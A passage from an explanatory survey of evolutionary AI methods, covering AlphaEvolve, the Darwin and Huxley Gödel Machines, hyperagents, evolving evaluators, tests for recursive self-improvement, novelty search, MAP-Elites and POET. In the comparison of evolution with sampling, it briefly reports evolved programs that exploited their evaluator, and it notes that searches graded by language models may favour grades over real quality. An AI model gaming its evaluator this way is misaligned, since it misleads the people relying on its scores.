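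The database combines a MAP-Elites grid with *islands*, populations that evolve separately. For example, *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), which adapts AlphaEvolve to programs that shorten text for language models, spreads 42 starting programs over six islands. Each island has a 48-cell grid that sorts programs by the complexity of their code and how much they shorten the text.

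For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a search procedure instead of evolving the answer directly. Each procedure gets a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a procedure that quickly searches millions of possibilities. Early procedures tend to make large improvements to poor answers, while later ones specialise in refining good answers.

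### What AlphaEvolve has found

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which takes 48 multiplications of single numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice on 4×4 matrices, on blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. Some earlier methods also needed fewer than 49, but nobody could apply them repeatedly to larger matrices. With repeated use, AlphaEvolve's method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's for 1,024×1,024 matrices. It does not save work on matrices of real numbers, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

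AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres is simple enough to work through by hand. A machine wastes capacity if it runs out of memory while its processor is still partly free, or the reverse. For each machine that could take a new job, the rule calculates *c*, the share of the free processor capacity the job would use, and *m*, the share of the free memory. It then ranks the machine by

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

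If a job would use half of the processor capacity and half of the memory on one machine, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would use 20 per cent of the processor capacity and 80 per cent of the memory on another, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The first machine ranks higher because the job would leave the second with plenty of processor capacity but little memory. Google tested the rule on data held back from the search before using it everywhere. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

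AlphaEvolve also improved how an important piece of Gemini's training code splits up large matrix multiplications. The code ran 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the code accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1 per cent saving is useful at Google's scale, but it is far from a runaway loop in which AI accelerates its own development.

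Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Ernest Davis of New York University counts thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch. Many of the improvements are tiny. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central one, up from the previous record of 592. It lowered the bound on a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

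Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the list to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again rediscovered most of the best known solutions and improved several. From small cases alone, it sometimes found a formula that works for every size of a problem. For one such formula, a second AI system wrote a proof and a third translated it into a form that a computer could check.

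Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025, as Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, lists newer uses:

- A model that corrects DNA sequencing errors now makes 30 per cent fewer mistakes in detecting genetic variants.
- A neural network for planning electricity grids finds workable solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent.
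- The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4 per cent.

These figures come from Google and its customers, and the update lists only successes. Work on other applications continues, including an attempt to speed up calculations on encrypted data, described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

### Eleven problems in computer systems

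OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, let people outside Google test the approach. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues used it on eleven problems from research on networks, databases and other computer systems. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost no more than about $20, not counting the hours or days people spent setting it up.

One problem was how to rent cheap cloud machines that the provider may take back at any time. When a job falls behind schedule, the best published policy uses every such machine it can get, so it wastes time setting up machines that soon disappear. The evolved policy tracks recent availability and, if there is time to spare, waits for it to become more stable. It saved 7 per cent more on average and still met every deadline. The search did better when it started from a simple policy than from the best published one, probably because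 starting from the published policy narrowed what it explored.

Another problem was how to spread work over the chips that run a large language model. The evolved program deals out the parts of the model in a zigzag. With loads of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and two chips, it gives 8 to the first chip, 6 and 4 to the second, and 2 to the first, so each chip has 10. For a real model, the evolved program took 3.7 milliseconds and an unpublished program from a leading AI company took 19.6. The evolved program was therefore about five times as fast, although the paper's summary table lists the improvement as twofold.

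Other results were less impressive. The search only matched the best known cost for moving data between clouds, and its method for compressing a model's weights made the model's predictions worse. In one version of a database-scheduling problem, the search rediscovered the best published algorithm, which the language model had probably seen in training.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method suits problems where a small, isolated piece of code determines performance and where tests are quick and reliable and need few resources. They do not recommend it for code whose parts interact across a large system, or for problems that standard optimisation software can already solve.

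### How much does evolution contribute?

Novikov and colleagues tested whether a strong language model could find many of these programs without evolution. They gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it could not build on earlier successes. The results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and touching spheres. The matrix result took 15 successive mutations, so it would have been hard to reach in one step.

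Outside researchers have found a smaller advantage. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* gave each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, on four of them, and repeated sampling with some earlier programs in the prompt did so on six. How people posed a problem mattered more than which method they used. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem, all three methods reached 0.3482. But the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and on the touching-spheres problem the three methods reached only 402 to 438, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

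Oved and colleagues made the most careful comparison of cost. They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five problems and compared them with thousands of independently written programs. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new candidate used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that determine a model's cost) as an independent one. The table shows evolution's best score divided by that of independent sampling, with the range across the three systems:

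| Problem | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Moving data between clouds | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Oved and colleagues attribute much of evolution's apparent advantage to unfair accounting, but in their own figures, measuring usage in tokens reduces the average advantage only from 9 to 7 per cent. Removing programs that exploited the evaluator had a far larger effect in one case, cutting the advantage from 406 to 2 per cent. The remaining margins are probably underestimates, because evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped, while sampling had nearly levelled off. Small margins can also matter, as when AlphaEvolve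 set a record for packing circles with an improvement of less than 0.1 per cent.

Evolution seems to help most when a good program can be improved many times, as in the triangle problem. Even then, some of the later improvements may not require evolution. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that, on mathematical problems, an ordinary tuning method can often match or beat a run's final result by adjusting the numerical settings of a program from the middle of the run.

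The choice of language model also matters, but a stronger model is not always better value. Georgiev and colleagues found that on one of the easier problems, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Runs that mixed in a cheaper model sometimes beat those that used only the strongest model, perhaps because its suggestions were more varied. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's general ability is distinct from its skill at improving candidates.

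None of these comparisons includes a single agent that tests and revises one program for hours on the same budget. Two 2026 results mentioned by Oved and colleagues suggest that such an agent would be a strong competitor. Jacob Beck and colleagues argue for dropping the archive and repeatedly sampling edits to the best verified program. Yoichi Ishibashi and colleagues found, on one task, that more reasoning about each candidate worked better than producing more candidates. Testing against a persistent agent would be the most useful comparison to run next.

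### The need for a cheap, reliable score

Every success described here depended on a program that could score candidates automatically. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. Even automatic tests can be too slow, since a thousand 12-hour tests run in sequence take 500 days. The score must also rise gradually as candidates improve, and Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when it does not.

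Writing a good evaluator can take hours or months. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but success in mathematics has an unusually exact definition. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months refining their goals and scores, because they discovered some requirements only when AlphaEvolve produced solutions that violated them.

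The need for an evaluator is a serious obstacle on the route to general-purpose AI, because new tasks in an open world do not come with one. Many everyday tasks, such as giving good advice, have no exact score. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, but the search may then favor programs that get high grades without having those qualities. Google DeepMind's 2026 update calls AlphaEvolve a "general-purpose system", which is fair in that the same loop works on genomes and delivery routes. But, as with evolved learning algorithms, the result is a separate program for each problem. So far, AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to general-purpose AI is indirect, through faster training and better chips for models that learn by gradients.

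## Can an agent evolve its own code?

A coding agent consists of a language model and a layer of ordinary code, called the *scaffold*, which gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and lets it edit files. Since the agent's job is to edit code, it can edit its own scaffold. An evolutionary search can then test the edited versions and build on the good ones.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The program starts with one part that works on its tasks by any ordinary method and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that formally describe how its hardware works, what its own code does, how its environment may behave and what counts as reward. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now will bring more expected reward than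 leaving the code as it is. Once it finds such a proof, the program switches to the new code, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

The machine could keep its current code and continue searching for a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than waiting. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources. But the machine must ignore every rewrite it cannot prove to be an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those may concern useful rewrites. A machine with limited time will also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

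A more basic obstacle for coding agents is that nobody has axioms from which to derive how a network with billions of weights will respond to a new tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool, which sounds useful but may help one agent and confuse another, depending on the task and on how the language model was trained. Instead of requiring a proof that a change will help, Zhang and colleagues therefore make the change and test whether the agent solves more tasks.

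### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) begins with an archive that holds one simple agent. This agent can run commands, and it can view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats these steps 80 times:

1. *Choose a parent.* The program draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring high scorers that have few working children.
2. *Find a weakness.* A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
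3. *Self-modify.* The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own scaffold.
4. *Test.* The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts up to 50 more, and on one benchmark the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. *Keep or discard.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

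An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the program is almost three times as likely to choose it. A childless agent that solves 20 per cent still gets 0.05. In one run, two agents in the line leading to the best one scored lower than their parents, in rounds 4 and 56, and a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

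Evolution changed only the scaffold, not the weights of the language models. OpenAI's o1 proposed the modifications, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all of them. The evolved agent had tools to view selected lines and replace a single passage instead of a whole file. It also attempted a task several times and used a language model to pick the best attempt. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping children.

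### Scores, comparisons and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, where they had to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. They compared the full system with three reduced versions. One always used the original agent to write the modifications. Another kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent, much like *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), a project from the same period. The last had no archive and always modified the latest working agent.

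| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the tasks. On all of Polyglot, the final agent scored 30.7 per cent and the starting agent 14.2. The final agent's drop from 38.0 on the subset is unsurprising, since the search had picked it for its performance there.

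The archive mattered most. Without it, the system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Self-modification mattered less. When the original agent wrote every change, the system still made about 60 per cent of the full system's gain. Even the remaining 40 per cent may not all come from self-modification, because the full system used more paid computation over the same number of rounds. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without the archive or without self-modification.

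The share of children that could still edit code is a better sign that the agents improved at modifying themselves. It was 51 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent when the original agent wrote the changes.

The evolved scaffolds also helped with models and benchmarks not used in the search, though unevenly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0 and 23.0 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. But the agent evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, and with either Claude model it beat the starting agent on Polyglot by little more than one point. Zhang and colleagues present these Claude results as evidence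 that the improvements carry over to other models, but such small gains are weak evidence. The Polyglot search tested agents with o3-mini, and much of what it found may have suited only that model.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that is good at fixing other people's code may still be poor at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score in the DGM correlated only weakly with how well its descendants did, with correlations of 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

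The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores a possible parent by the combined passes and failures of the agent and all its descendants. This family is called a clade, a term from the biologist Julian Huxley. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 3 of 10 each, while agent B passes 4 and its children pass 6 and 7. A does better than B on its own, but A's family passes 12 of 30 tasks and B's passes 17, so the program usually chooses B. It chooses by drawing at random around these rates, so that families with few results still get a chance. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a child that keeps failing.

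The family rate correlated much better with the success of descendants, at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results were given more weight. Without this weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the DGM's measure.

Wang and colleagues gave both systems the same starting agent and 800 task attempts. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, the new system solved 56.7 per cent and the DGM 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was clearer. The new system used 517 processor-hours and the DGM 1,231, while on Polyglot the new system used 347 and the DGM 2,385. Part of the reduction came from running tests and modifications in parallel.

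In a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 mini as the fixed model, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tested the winning agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1 per cent, up from 34.8 for its ancestor. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold, solved 39.6 per cent with the same model. The difference is one task, so the claim of "human-level" agent design is fair for this benchmark, but the evolved agent was not clearly better.

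Agents can get some of these benefits without an evolutionary search. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes new tools while it works on a task, with no archive or population. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it solved five more than the best of three earlier self-evolving agents, a lead of 8.3 percentage points, and it needed no costly run beforehand.

### Making the improver editable

In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve, and the agents could not alter it. The system also relied on the coincidence that modifying an agent and solving its test tasks both require programming. If the task were writing poetry, an agent that improved at it would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

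*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026), which has the same lead author as the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), combines a *task agent* and a *meta agent* in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies the program, including the meta agent's own code. In the main experiments, the language model, the tests and the method for choosing parent programs remained fixed.

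In coding, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM. When predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, they reached 71 per cent accuracy on unseen papers, while the unmodified DGM scored zero. A DGM that people had adapted to the task reached 59 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference from 71. The rise from zero to 71 also exaggerates the progress, because the starting agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, and random guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

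Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether evolved meta agents could produce better agents for a new task. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, froze them, and gave each one 50 attempts to produce a task agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from the same basic task agent, the evolved meta agents raised accuracy from zero to 62 per cent, while the original meta agent typically failed to raise it at all. The evolved meta agents had learned to keep records of which changes had helped and notes on what to try next. In one note, a meta agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two.

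This advantage nearly disappeared in a longer test. When the meta agents could keep changing, the evolved ones reached 64 per cent after 200 rounds and those that started from scratch reached 61 per cent, not a significant difference. Experience from other tasks had given the evolved agents a head start, but their gains did not clearly compound. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

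### Evolving the evaluator

All these systems rely on a fixed test, which becomes useless once agents solve nearly everything in it, and many tasks have no good test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve as well. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do too.

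Scores would be impossible to compare if the evaluator changed constantly, so the system divides the search into periods and uses one fixed evaluator to score every agent within each period. During that time, the search also develops candidate evaluators and tests them against a fixed set of human or objective judgments, such as code changes already known to be good or bad. A candidate that does better than the current evaluator replaces it at the end of the period, and the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

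The main result concerns DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. An evolving code reviewer judged the agents' work alongside the benchmark's own tests. The comparison system combined hyperagents with the Huxley method of choosing parents but kept its evaluator fixed. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra, with the coding agents set to low reasoning effort. The table shows the share of unseen tasks that each version solved:

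| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a simple scaffold | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The evolving evaluator helped at every level of reasoning effort, but the lead of the resulting scaffold over the simple one shrank from 13.3 points at low effort to 2.7 at high effort. At high effort, the scaffold evolved under a fixed evaluator did slightly worse than the simple one. The evolved scaffold may mostly supply checks and planning that the model can do for itself when it has more time to reason.

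The evidence is weaker for tasks without an objective test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted the evolved writer's papers 40.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 per cent for the fixed-evaluator system's papers. No humans reviewed the papers, one of the four AI reviewers came from the same evolutionary search, and the strictest accepted only 5 per cent. In Olympiad mathematics, the evolved proof writer scored 4.33 out of 7 and a system designed by people scored 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues removed their evolved grader from the panel, the evolved proof writer scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08.

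### Improvement and recursive improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, means that a change makes the system better at finding the next change. A system can improve many times without doing this. The test for recursion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a retained change affects how the system produces the next improvement. That effect may still be harmful or too small to matter.

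Rising scores don't show that an agent is getting better at improving itself, because a fixed improver can also produce a long series of gains. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a *swap test*. Suppose an agent's score rises from 20 to 40 per cent over ten rounds. Researchers would give the original improver and the latest one separate copies of the 20 per cent agent and the same budget. If both reach 30 per cent, the improver has not got better, and the earlier rise came from accumulated changes. If the original reaches 30 per cent and the latest reaches 35, the improver has got better. To show that improvement is accelerating, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage keeps growing.

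Few studies compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, of which 90 described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Among the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only 4 made this one. Only 22 per cent of the 90 checked the results of two or more complete runs. Claims that lack this evidence may still be true.

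By this standard, the DGM's comparison with a fixed modifier is suggestive but not enough. The agents it compared had different starting points as well as different ways of making changes, and their budgets were unequal. The transfer experiment with hyperagents comes much closer to meeting the standard, since the old and new meta agents started from the same task agent and had the same number of attempts. It is good evidence that an improver can get better, at least once and on one new task. The longer experiment produced no reliable evidence that such improvements compound.

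The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) similarly concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Another survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (November 2026), also stresses that a stronger agent does not necessarily have a stronger method of improvement.

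### What AI companies report

AI companies describe a different kind of self-improvement, in which agents help develop the next model. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development at Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast that agents now control part of its computing power and run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. He added that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control or which experiments they run.

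Days later, Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models, four of which appeared between 13 October and 18 November. He was probably using the term more loosely, which would explain the apparent contradiction with the podcast. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that AI systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find faults, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

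Anthropic also places full recursion in the future. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a July survey with the same main title as Wu and colleagues' survey, summarises an essay in which the company describes a gradual shift: people wrote all the code until 2023, agents now delegate work to other agents, and in the final stage agents would design and train their successors.

None of these accounts describes an evolutionary method. An agent can plan an experiment, read the result and plan another, much as a person would, without keeping a population or selecting among variants. Evolution does contribute in places, as when AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training slightly faster. Sakana AI used it more directly in its 2024 LLM-Squared project, in which a language model proposed and refined ways of training language models over several generations. This produced a new method for learning from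 people's preferences. The search changed how models learn, which the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors have not yet done.

The companies' work changes the models themselves, so it could have much larger effects than an evolved scaffold. It is also harder to assess, because outsiders can examine the DGM's scores, costs and comparisons but cannot tell from Kavukcuoglu's statements how quickly Gemini would have improved without the agents. Faster releases may also reflect more computing power, more staff or a decision to release smaller updates more often.

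## Can evolution prepare a system for tasks nobody has specified?

The evolved programs and coding agents described so far were all tested on the work they were meant to do, but nobody can write such a test for a task that has not appeared yet.

Researchers usually try to prepare a system for unspecified tasks by evolving diverse abilities in advance, hoping that one will suit a new task or at least provide a good starting point. The search then has to reward variety as well as success. Some systems also invent their own practice tasks.

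### Rewarding novelty

A fitness function can lead a search into a dead end even when the goal is known. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studies this problem with simulated robots in mazes.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (0, 10). A corridor leads straight towards the goal but stops at a wall just before it, and the real route begins with a turn to the right. The fitness function rewards robots for finishing close to the goal. One robot drives into the dead end and finishes at (0, 9), 1 unit away. Another turns right and finishes at (6, 2), 10 units away. Selection favours the first robot, although only the second is on the real route. Most slightly mutated copies of the first robot will run into the same wall.

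*Novelty search* ignores the goal. It keeps an archive of the places where earlier robots finished and rewards new robots for finishing far from them. If the archive contains (0, 8) and (1, 8), the robot in the dead end is 1 unit from the nearest of these points, while the other is about 7.8 units away and becomes the preferred parent. Once robots have covered the dead end, new robots are rewarded only for finishing elsewhere in the maze, which includes the goal.

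Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than rewarding progress in both maze navigation and two-legged walking. Novelty search nearly always succeeds on harder mazes, where rewarding progress almost always fails.

This works partly because a walled maze has a limited number of places to finish. Measuring behaviour by finishing position also builds in knowledge of the task. If the archive recorded wheel speeds instead, the search could keep finding new ways to spin on the spot. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, add that a search for novelty alone can count random noise as discovery.

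### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not reward improvements to a behaviour it has already found. *Quality-diversity search* searches for many different behaviours and a good version of each. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, the best-known method of this kind. Lehman, Jain and colleagues used it for the mass-and-spring robots described earlier, keeping only the best robot in each cell of a grid.

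For example, a search for walking robots might measure how much each robot uses its left leg and its right leg. The score is the distance the robot walks in a minute:

| | Right leg: little | Right leg: moderate | Right leg: heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left leg: heavy | 4 m | 7 m | 9 m |
| Left leg: moderate | 1 m | 6 m | 8 m |
| Left leg: little | empty | 2 m | 5 m |

The program picks a robot from the grid at random, say the one that walks 9 metres, and mutates it. The child hops on its left leg, hardly uses its right and covers 6 metres. An ordinary search might discard it for doing worse than its parent. But it belongs in the top left cell, where the current robot covers only 4 metres, so it replaces that robot. If the right leg later breaks, the grid already contains a way of walking that hardly uses that leg.

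*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* describes using the grid as a set of alternatives from which a new search can start when the original behaviour stops working. Quality-diversity search can also look for many kinds of unsafe behaviour.

The grid prepares a robot for a broken leg because someone chose leg use as a measure. It contains nothing to help a robot open a door. The grid also grows quickly as measures are added. With ten intervals per measure, two measures give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites already needs a great many evaluations. They propose to reduce the number by exploiting similarities among the best candidates, whose encodings may be alike even if their behaviours differ.

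### Evolving the tasks as well

In MAP-Elites the behaviours vary but the environment stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the environment evolve too, which was the part of Clune's AI-generating algorithms that he thought hardest. Their agents are small neural networks that control a two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world. POET begins with level ground and one untrained agent, then repeats four steps:

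1. *Create terrains.* Once an agent scores at least 200 on its terrain, the program may copy the terrain with random changes, such as wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground.
2. *Filter them.* A new terrain must be neither too hard nor too easy, so the program keeps it only if its starting agent scores between 50 and 300. It gives priority to terrains unlike earlier ones.
3. *Train the agents.* Evolution strategies improve each agent on its own terrain, using 512 noisy copies per update.
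4. *Transfer them.* The program regularly tries agents on each other's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

Suppose an agent scores 240 on a terrain with gaps up to 2 units wide. If it scores 120 on a copy with gaps up to 2.4, the program keeps the new terrain. If it scores 10 on another copy that also has tall stumps, the program discards that copy. At most 20 terrains are active at once, and the program removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

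Transferring agents between terrains can help them find better ways to move. One agent learned to cross level ground in a crouch, which worked but was inefficient. On a terrain with small stumps, a copy of it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright agent back to the level ground, where further training raised its score to 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

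Wang and colleagues counted a terrain as solved if the agent reached the end with a score of at least 230. They took five difficult terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each one in five separate runs. The best scores ranged from 14 to 40. Agents lost 100 points for falling, so these agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still.

Starting direct training on level ground and gradually making the terrain harder often worked for the easiest of three classes of POET terrain, but not for the other two. Without transfer, POET itself solved no terrain in the hardest class. With transfer on, about half of the attempts to replace a resident agent found a better one.

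These tests favour POET, because the researchers chose the terrains from among its successes. Researchers cannot direct POET towards a terrain of their own choosing, and it might never reach that terrain. The gradual training was also limited to the number of steps POET had used on the terrain and its direct ancestors, which excludes the steps POET used to train agents on other terrains at the same time. The results still show that training on a varied set of tasks can produce skills that direct training does not.

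POET's tasks all involved walking over obstacles, and each agent specialised in its own terrain. The gaps and stumps also had maximum sizes, so POET would eventually run out of harder terrains. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, reports that the original also had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

### Letting a language model choose

A generator can keep producing slightly different gaps that are at the right difficulty but not worth learning. It also needs a way to judge which tasks are interesting, but interestingness is hard to define and harder to measure. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using language models for this, because they have learned about what people find worthwhile from a vast amount of human writing. Its system looks for tasks that are both learnable and interesting.

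*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) replaced the fixed list of obstacles with a language model that writes new tasks and environments as code. The model sees a few related tasks from an archive and proposes another. The system then finds the most similar tasks in the archive and asks a model whether the new one is interesting compared with them. This check is useful because the whole archive won't fit into one prompt, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one.

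*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) applies similar methods to tasks for language models. One prompt contains an existing family of tasks and summaries of others, with instructions to create a new family that is more complex or tests a different ability. Other prompts are for creating easier or harder versions.

Because the tasks are written in code, their possible range is enormous. But the search now depends on which tasks the language model rates as interesting. If it keeps giving high ratings to the same kinds of task, the tasks will become repetitive.

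### Novel and learnable

Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and interesting things without a final goal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give this idea a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of outputs, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if the outputs are both:

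- *novel*, meaning that for every t and every later T there is a still later output T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) is greater than ℓ(t, T);
- *learnable*, meaning that ℓ(t, T) falls as t rises, so that seeing more of the sequence always helps.

For example, an observer who has seen ten outputs might predict the twentieth with an error of 3 and the fortieth with an error of 5. Novelty requires this increase. If the error for the twentieth falls to 2 after the observer has seen fifteen outputs, the sequence is also consistent with learnability.

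A television showing random static fails the test because the observer soon learns everything about it, and after that nothing is novel. Repeatedly switching the television to unrelated random channels creates novelty, but earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

The answer depends on the observer. A student of aerospace engineering could learn from a series of increasingly advanced aircraft designs, but a mouse could not, and an alien with far better technology would find nothing new in them.

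By this definition, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, POET and AdA as open-ended, though all three are narrow systems. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, is open-ended for people because it kept finding surprising strategies and players improved by studying them. AdA is an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

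An open-ended system may also leave something important unexplored. Researchers later found strategies that beat programs modelled on AlphaGo's successor and were easy enough for amateurs to learn. A system that has to cope with unforeseen tasks could have similar gaps.

### Does superhuman AI need it?

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

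1. A superhuman system would do a wide range of tasks better than any human, so it would have to find solutions that people do not have.
2. People can use and oversee those solutions only if they can learn to understand them.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be endlessly novel to an observer who has learned the patterns in that dataset.
4. Nobody is likely to collect a dataset that teaches open-ended discovery, because people rarely record the whole process by which ideas develop.
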